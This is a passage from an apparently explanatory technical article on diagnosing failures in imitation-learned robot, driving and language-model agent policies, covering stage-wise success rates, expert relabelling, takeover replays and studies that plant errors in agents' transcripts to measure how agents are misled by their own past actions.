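| A | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 15 of 15 | 83% |
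| B | 16 of 17 | 12 of 16 | 11 of 12 | 65% |
| C | 23 of 23 | 5 of 23 | 4 of 5 | 17% |

Policy C flipped the pancake every time, but its overall success rate was very low because most of its runs failed at one step, picking the pancake up.

Success rates for later stages need careful interpretation, because only runs that passed the earlier stages reach them. Suppose half of all starts are easy, and a policy grips the object only in those. It places a gripped object correctly 90% of the time from an easy start and would do so 30% of the time from a hard one. Its measured placing rate is 90%. If engineers improve the grip so that it always works, the measured rate drops to 60%, although the policy places objects as well as before from each kind of start. The same caution applies to Cowling's success rate among rollouts in which the arm started.

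### Four measurements on one failure

Stages locate a failure but don't explain it. Four measurements, taken in order, can narrow down the cause:

1. Measure the policy's error on logged states.
2. Let the policy act, have an expert label the states it reached with the right action, and measure its error there.
3. Let the expert take over from some of those states, and see whether the run can still succeed.
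4. In the same states, change the suspected feature, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the policy's action changes.

The second step collects the same kind of labels as DAgger, but uses them only for measurement, not for training. The table shows how the four measurements apply to the examples from earlier sections. The suspected feature is the previous action.

| Example | Error on the log | Error on its own states | Expert takes over | Previous action changed |
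|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy B, misreads the light | 5% | 5% | Run recovers | No effect |
| Policy A, copies its last action | 5% | About 50% | Run recovers | Policy's action changes |
| Car that can't steer back from the verge | 1% | About 37% over 100 steps | Run recovers | No effect |
| Same car on a cliff road | 1% | No right action after the fall | Run is lost | No effect |
| Robot that passes an obstacle on the other side | High | High | Not needed | No effect |

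The first two measurements distinguish policy B from policy A, but only the fourth distinguishes policy A from the car on the verge. In both of these cases, the policy does well on the log and badly on its own states. Both also do well for a while after the expert takes over, because one correct action puts the car back on the road and gives policy A a correct action to copy.

Replacing a feature during the policy's own run can also show how much of the gap that feature accounts for. If the previous action in policy A's input is replaced at each step with the one the expert would have taken, policy A's error falls from about 50% to 5%, which closes the whole gap. The remaining error is 5% because the right action stays the same from one step to the next 95% of the time. For the car on the verge, the same replacement changes nothing.

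Equal errors, as with policy B, rule out reliance only on features that the policy's own actions disturb. A policy that relies on the colour of a wall would also show errors of 5% and 5% as long as the wall stayed the same colour. If changing the suspected feature has no effect, the policy may still depend on another feature that nobody changed.

Policy A's row is also ambiguous because it shows that the policy depends on its previous action, but not why it learned to. The log may omit the light, the light may rarely have changed during recording, or the network may not distinguish colours well enough. A second expert can check for the first cause by labelling the same states using only the policy's inputs. If that expert does no better than guessing, the inputs lack information the task requires, and more demonstrations of the same kind won't help. If the expert does well, the problem is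 the range of the data or the network, and retraining with one of them changed can show which.

The timing of the errors also helps identify their cause. Policy A's error starts at 5% and rises because the effects of feedback build up over time. A policy that fails because the room is darker than in the recordings will probably have a high error from the first step, before its actions have changed anything.

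Researchers who test features in complete rollouts instead of single states need to change one feature at a time. Snyder and colleagues tested a policy that cleans up a spill. It succeeded in 80% of trials with a white towel and a short blue mug, and in 28% with a checked towel and a tall cyan mug. With STEP, they needed only 8 to 13 trials per condition to confirm the difference. The towel's pattern shouldn't affect the right action, but a taller mug may require a different grasp. Testing all four combinations of towel and mug would separate their effects.

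### Labelling unfamiliar states

The second measurement depends on accurate labels, which can be hard for an expert to provide. An expert controlling a robot normally sees how it responds and corrects continuously, but can't do this when labeling a still image. The policy may also have brought the robot into a position that the expert has never seen. Even when the expert can easily tell that the robot should grip an object lower, a label for a continuous policy has to be a set of joint commands.

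Repeating some labels shows how unreliable they are. Suppose there are two possible actions, and the expert contradicts an earlier label 20% of the time. If each label is wrong independently with probability r, then 2r(1 − r) = 0.2, so r is about 11%. A policy with a true error of e will appear to have an error of

e(1 − 2r) + r.

Policy B would then seem to err in 15% of its own states, three times its error rate on the log, and an engineer might wrongly blame feedback. Policy A's apparent error rate would still be about 50%. Solving the formula for e corrects the estimate, provided the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the policy's. They may well be related if the expert can see the policy's action and tends to accept it, so the action should be hidden from the expert. It also helps to mix logged states with the policy's own, so that both are labelled by the same procedure.

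When policy A is wrong, it stays wrong until the light changes, so 100 consecutive labels from one run give about as much information about its error rate as five independent labels. Collecting a few labels from each of many runs is a better use of the expert's time.

Having an expert take over from the policy mid-run requires no labels, because only the run's success or failure counts. But people tend to step in when a run looks bad, so their takeovers are not a fair sample. A better design pauses each run at a fixed moment and randomly assigns either the expert or the policy to continue. Suppose the expert then succeeds in 18 of 20 runs and the policy in 6 of 20. The states were recoverable, and the policy failed because of what it did after the pause. If the expert also succeeded in only 6, either the runs were already unrecoverable at the pause or the task was too hard for the robot.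 Trials in which the expert performs the whole task with the same controls would distinguish these two explanations.

### Replaying a takeover

On public roads, a safety driver can't decide at random whether to take over. When the driver takes over, nobody sees what the software would have done. Driving companies, including Waymo, estimate this by simulation. They reconstruct the scene from the car's sensor records, start the simulation at the moment of takeover, leave the software in control, and check whether the car would have hit anything.

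Bareinboim and colleagues call this kind of question, about one particular event, imagining. The answer depends on how the other road users would have behaved, but the recording shows only how they responded to the human driver. Suppose a pedestrian steps out, the driver brakes hard, and the pedestrian, seeing this, keeps walking. In the replay, the software brakes later. If the simulated pedestrian repeats the recorded movement, the car may hit them, even though a real pedestrian would have stopped. A simulated pedestrian who reacts to the car can avoid this error, but only as well as the model of pedestrians allows. The conclusion is more secure if both kinds of simulated pedestrian give the same result.

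Small errors in timing can also change the outcome. A car travelling at 54 km/h and braking at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 19 metres. If it starts braking half a second later, it needs about 26 metres, and it would hit a pedestrian 22 metres ahead at roughly 26 km/h. The replay therefore has to reproduce the software's delays as well as its decisions.

If a policy copies its own past actions, the result of a replay depends on when the replay starts. If it starts at the takeover, the policy's recent inputs reflect its own driving, and the fault persists. If it starts a few seconds later, those inputs reflect the safety driver's corrections, so the policy has good actions to copy.

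A replay by itself shows whether the takeover was necessary, but not why the software went wrong. To investigate why, engineers can rerun the scene with one input changed, which is the fourth measurement, carried out in simulation. They can't use replays to study mistakes that no driver noticed, because those mistakes produced no takeover to replay.

### Records from the field

Field data come from the conditions that matter, but usually nobody assigned those conditions. Suppose a company replaces version 1 of its software with version 2 and counts takeovers per 1,000 km.

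| | City | Motorway | Share of distance in the city | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 80% | 1.64 |
| Version 2 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 20% | 0.72 |

Version 2 is worse on both kinds of road, but its overall rate is less than half as high because it drove mostly on motorways. Comparing the versions on each kind of road separately corrects this, but is possible only because the company recorded the road type. Weather, traffic or more relaxed safety drivers could distort the comparison in the same way.

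One verified collision in a driving record proves that a failure is possible. A long record without collisions limits how common they can be under the conditions driven. If collisions are independent and their rate is constant, a million kilometres without one gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about three collisions per million kilometres. This limit doesn't apply to a new city or a new version of the software.

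Randomly assigning even one factor allows a causal conclusion about that factor. In RoboArena, evaluators chose their own scenes, but the server chose the policies at random, so a difference between policies can't come from one of them systematically getting easier scenes. Nobody randomized the lighting or the camera angle, so if policies failed more often in dim rooms, the reason could be that evaluators happened to set harder tasks there. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes it hard to vary one condition at a time, and recommend smaller controlled tests for that. A driving company could likewise assign software versions to cars at random within each city, which would make the versions comparable without controlling the traffic.

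## Language-model agents that condition on their own actions

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to operate software. The model receives an instruction and a transcript of the work so far, then writes the next action, such as a click, a command or a message. The program carries out the action and adds it and its result to the transcript. The model's inputs at every step therefore include the agent's own past actions, as they do for robots and cars that copy their past actions. Hiding these actions is rarely possible, because the model needs them to track which parts of the task are finished.

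### Two boxes

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows how this input can mislead a model that has learned its training data perfectly. In its example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. The training data includes the expert's choice and the contents of the opened box, but not what the expert knew. A sequence model trained on this data correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize.

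Now the model has to choose. It has no information about the prize, so it picks a box at random, say box 1, and the choice becomes part of its input. In the recordings, the expert chose box 1 only when the prize was there. Write θ for the prize's location and a for the chosen box. Bayes' rule then gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.

The model now assigns a probability of 100% to finding the prize, and it would have done the same after picking box 2, but the true chance is 50%.

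The mistake lies in the factor P(a | θ), which is the chance that an informed expert would choose box a. No informed expert made this choice. If we treat the choice as an intervention, the factor drops out and

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = 0.5.

Ortega and colleagues call the false inference a self-delusion. It is the error that kept Swamy and colleagues' cloned policy on the wrong button.

The error does no harm if the observations already reveal the hidden variable. If the right box were labeled, for example, the model's own choice would add no information. We should therefore expect the error to do harm mainly when the environment's responses are ambiguous. Language models often work in such conditions, and they learn from text that other people wrote. A person who writes "the bug is in the date parser" has usually checked, so an agent that writes the same sentence as a guess may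 continue as if someone had checked.

### Two error signals

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on interactions in which it makes its own choices. It needs two kinds of error signal:

- The factual signal scores the model's prediction of each observation against what actually happened after its own action.
- The counterfactual signal scores its prediction of the expert's action. The model predicts what the expert would do, then draws its own action from that prediction and remembers it. The expert, who knows the hidden variable, then reveals the action that he or she would have taken, and the loss is −log of the probability that the model gave to it.

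Suppose the model must choose a box twice before either is opened. In the recordings, an expert who chooses box 1 first always chooses it again, so a cloned model learns to repeat its first choice. With the counterfactual signal, the model's first choice is random, and the expert then names box 1 in half the rounds and box 2 in the rest. The loss is lowest when the model gives each box a probability of 50%, so the model learns that its own first choice carries no information.

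Recordings alone can't supply the counterfactual signal. If the model picks box 1 in a round where the expert picked box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have followed. Another recording that starts with box 1 can't fill the gap, because it comes from a round where the prize was somewhere else. This is true even if the recordings contain every possible sequence.

These labels resemble DAgger's. When distribution shift is the only problem, their advantage over plain cloning shrinks as the network predicts the expert better. But Ortega and colleagues point out that the bias from a hidden variable remains no matter how good the network is or how large the log is.

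### Inserting errors into the transcript

Researchers can test whether real language models are misled by their own past output by editing that output and observing what the models do next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. In each turn, it gets one word and must add that word's number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model updates the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

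All but the smallest of the models that Sinha and colleagues tested first were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs, which corresponds to an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Long transcripts alone could cause this, so the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100.

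When the history contains no errors, any drop in accuracy since the first turn comes from length. Very large models had almost no such drop. But as the share of inserted errors rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, including in the very large models. Whether earlier answers were right doesn't affect how to add the next number, so this further drop is direct evidence of causal misalignment.

The two-box argument may explain why a model makes more errors after its own mistakes, with the writer's reliability as the hidden variable. Suppose 99% of writers make errors in 1% of turns, and the other 1% make errors in half of them. A good predictor of text would put the chance of an error at 1.5% at the start, 17% after one error and 48% after two. Raising the estimate this way is sensible when predicting what a stranger will write next, but a model doing a sum should not become more likely to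 err because it has already erred. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that the model produces the most likely continuation of a faulty transcript.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering were not affected even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer to those answers. This may be because reinforcement learning made them less likely to continue a pattern, or because the program removed their earlier reasoning from the transcript. For models without reasoning, keeping only the most recent turns helped. That works for a running total, where the last answer is enough to continue, but not for most office tasks.

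Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% resembled this effect. These percentages are much weaker evidence than the experiment, because an agent that repeats an action may be relying on its own record or may have failed to find a better action.

### Later editing experiments

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers to mathematics and programming problems in *Pigeonholing*, either as the model's own earlier replies or as the user's suggestion. They report that performance dropped by 38% in mathematics and 40% in programming for strong models. One of these was Gemini 2.5 Pro with limited reasoning, so reasoning may not protect every model on every task. In smaller models, performance fell by at least a further 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Repeating a guess adds no evidence that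 it is right, but a model may treat each copy as a fresh judgement. Wrong suggestions from the user also lowered performance, so part of the effect may come from seeing any answer, whoever gave it.

Deleting a model's history can stop it from repeating an error without solving the task. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) asked models to revise a text to an exact length and identified moments when they were stuck in a recurring error. In a pilot with 60 such moments, the model escaped the error in 10.0% of cases with the full history and 66.7% without it, but final success stayed between 0% and 5%. The history had kept the model stuck, but it wasn't the main obstacle to success. Deleting it also removed the feedback on earlier drafts, so the model's own drafts may not be the only cause of the repetition.

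A small edit to the transcript can fail to change an action even when the action depends on the transcript. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested an agent that had to leave a file alone if it was locked. Changing "locked" to "unlocked" at one point in Qwen3-8B's reasoning made the command to move the file about 67 times as likely, but the agent still never moved it. Replacing the whole reasoning had a much larger effect on the same probability. In one edited example from another model, the reasoning listed the file as unlocked and then said not to touch it. An unchanged command therefore doesn't show that the action is independent of the transcript, because the unedited text may still contain the original conclusion.

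Training on planted errors has had mixed results. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in chains of reasoning and used supervised learning to train models to notice and correct them. This barely helped, because the planted mistakes differed from the ones the models made. Even when a model caught its own error, it often repeated the original mistake. Nam and colleagues did better with reinforcement learning, in which the model answers for itself after a planted error and is rewarded if it is right. Performance after bad context was 43% to 60% better than with the same training without planted errors. This fits Ortega and colleagues' argument that a model has to practise on its own actions, but the two studies also differ in their tasks and in where they put the errors.

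### When the world still holds the error

In the running-total task, an error exists only in the transcript, so correcting the transcript removes it. But an agent that has booked the wrong venue has also changed the world. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, edited the transcript and the world separately. In their first experiment, an agent filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up values and committing them. They saved the state at 319 moments when an agent had committed a wrong value, then had gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5 continue from copies with the same grid but different transcripts. They measured the share of the next two or three outstanding entries that were correct at the end.

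| Change to the transcript | Entries correct at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 50.1% |
| Added note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Added note that names the error and gives the right value | 65.8% |
| Wrong action rewritten as if the agent had committed the right value | 43.7% |

The last two versions both contain the right value, but the models did worse with the rewritten action than with no edit. This suggests that they did not simply copy whatever value they saw, since the rewritten action should then have helped. Skipping the entry that the transcript marked as done could explain some of the loss, but more of it fell on the other entries, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for this.

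The second experiment used simulated everyday apps. After an agent wrote to a database, Pakhomov and colleagues set the receipt in the transcript to report success or failure, and independently kept or undid the write. The table shows the share of tasks that the same two models then completed.

| | Receipt reports success | Receipt reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Write missing from the database | 28% | 45% |
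| Write present in the database | 49% | 38% |

A success receipt helped when it was true but did harm when it was false. After a success receipt, the models repeated the request in 53% of runs if the write was missing and in only 10% if it was present, so they must often have noticed the state of the database rather than relying on the receipt alone. The failure receipt also stated that no data had changed, which may account for part of the difference between the two receipts' effects.

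These results show that agents depend on their transcripts, but the results are poor evidence of causal misalignment. A receipt comes from the environment and normally does indicate what the agent should do next, so an agent that trusts a forged one is relying on a normally reliable signal that is false in this case. The grid experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the agent's own action, because the rewritten action came with a matching receipt. Both models in that experiment also continued transcripts that other models had produced, so the actions weren't really their own. In the database experiment, only gpt-5.5 continued its own work. A cleaner test would leave the receipts alone and change only an unsupported claim by the agent, such as a guess about where a file is.

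### Recorded steps and live tasks

Most evaluations of software agents leave transcripts unedited. They either score the agent's next action on recorded tasks, as in Mind2Web for websites and AndroidControl for phones, or let it carry out whole tasks, as in Online-Mind2Web and AndroidWorld. The recorded tests are open-loop, and each step comes with a history of correct actions that someone else took. A gap between the two scores might therefore seem to measure how much an agent's own actions mislead it.

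In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared step accuracy on recordings with success in AndroidWorld for six models and found a rank correlation of 0.66. They also tried a semi-online score, which puts the model's own action and reasoning into the history for later steps when its action matches the recorded one, and uses the recorded action otherwise. This raised step accuracy and increased the correlation to 0.77. With six models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking could produce that increase, and a correlation of 0.66 or stronger in either direction would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The method also leaves every action that differs from the recording out of the history, so it can't show what happens after the agent makes a mistake.

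Agents sometimes score higher in live tests than on recordings. *UItron* (2025) found this consistently for the same model in Chinese phone apps. An agent can explore and recover in a live app, but a single mismatch with a recording fails the whole task. *WebCanvas* (2024) describes the same strict rule for Mind2Web, but its own live test checks whether the agent reaches certain intermediate states. Under the strict rule, an agent that matches each recorded step 90% of the time would complete only about 35% of ten-step tasks, if its mismatches are independent.

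In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), most agents completed about 30% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, and the best result in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 42.3%. These live scores depend on both the model and the program that operates the browser. On that leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% with one program and 36.7% with another. A fair comparison of live scores with scores on recordings would have to use the same program for both.

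The measured improvement in a model can depend on which live test is used. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training raised its smaller model's score by 15.6 points on AndroidWorld but only 4.0 on Online-Mind2Web. The larger model gained 12.2 and 8.7 points, respectively.

At least three things can separate a recorded score from a live one, and they differ in what they say about the agent.

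A user can often reach a page through either a menu or the search box, but the recording shows only one route. An agent that chose at random between two equally good actions at every step would match the recording only half the time, even though it made no mistakes. Yang and colleagues call this partial verifiability and give it as a reason why step scores predict live success poorly. These mismatches reflect a fault in the measure and are not evidence of causal misalignment.

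A shop may have changed its website since the recording, by moving the basket button for example, or stopped selling the product. An agent may then fail because it has never seen a page like the new one, or because the task has become impossible. The failure is evidence of causal misalignment only if the change was irrelevant to the right action. To check, a researcher could save the page, alter only an irrelevant feature such as its colours, and see whether the agent clicks somewhere else.

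**States the agent created.** After a wrong click, the agent may face a half-completed form or a basket with the wrong item in it. Recordings of competent users don't contain such pages, so the agent may fail for lack of examples. It may also fail because its transcript shows that it chose the item, and it treats that choice as evidence that the item was right. Only the second is causal misalignment, and a live success rate can't distinguish the two.

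Pakhomov and colleagues' method of restoring a saved state could separate causal misalignment from prediction error. A researcher would save the page that the agent's mistake produced and have an expert label the right next action. The agent would continue from that page twice, once with its own transcript and once with a list of the same events that doesn't present them as its own decisions. Suppose it chooses correctly in 60% of such cases with the transcript and in 80% with the list. Because the page and the right action are the same in both, the 20-point difference comes from how the agent reads the record of its own actions. The errors that remain in 20% of cases with the list would need another explanation, such as a lack of training on similar pages.
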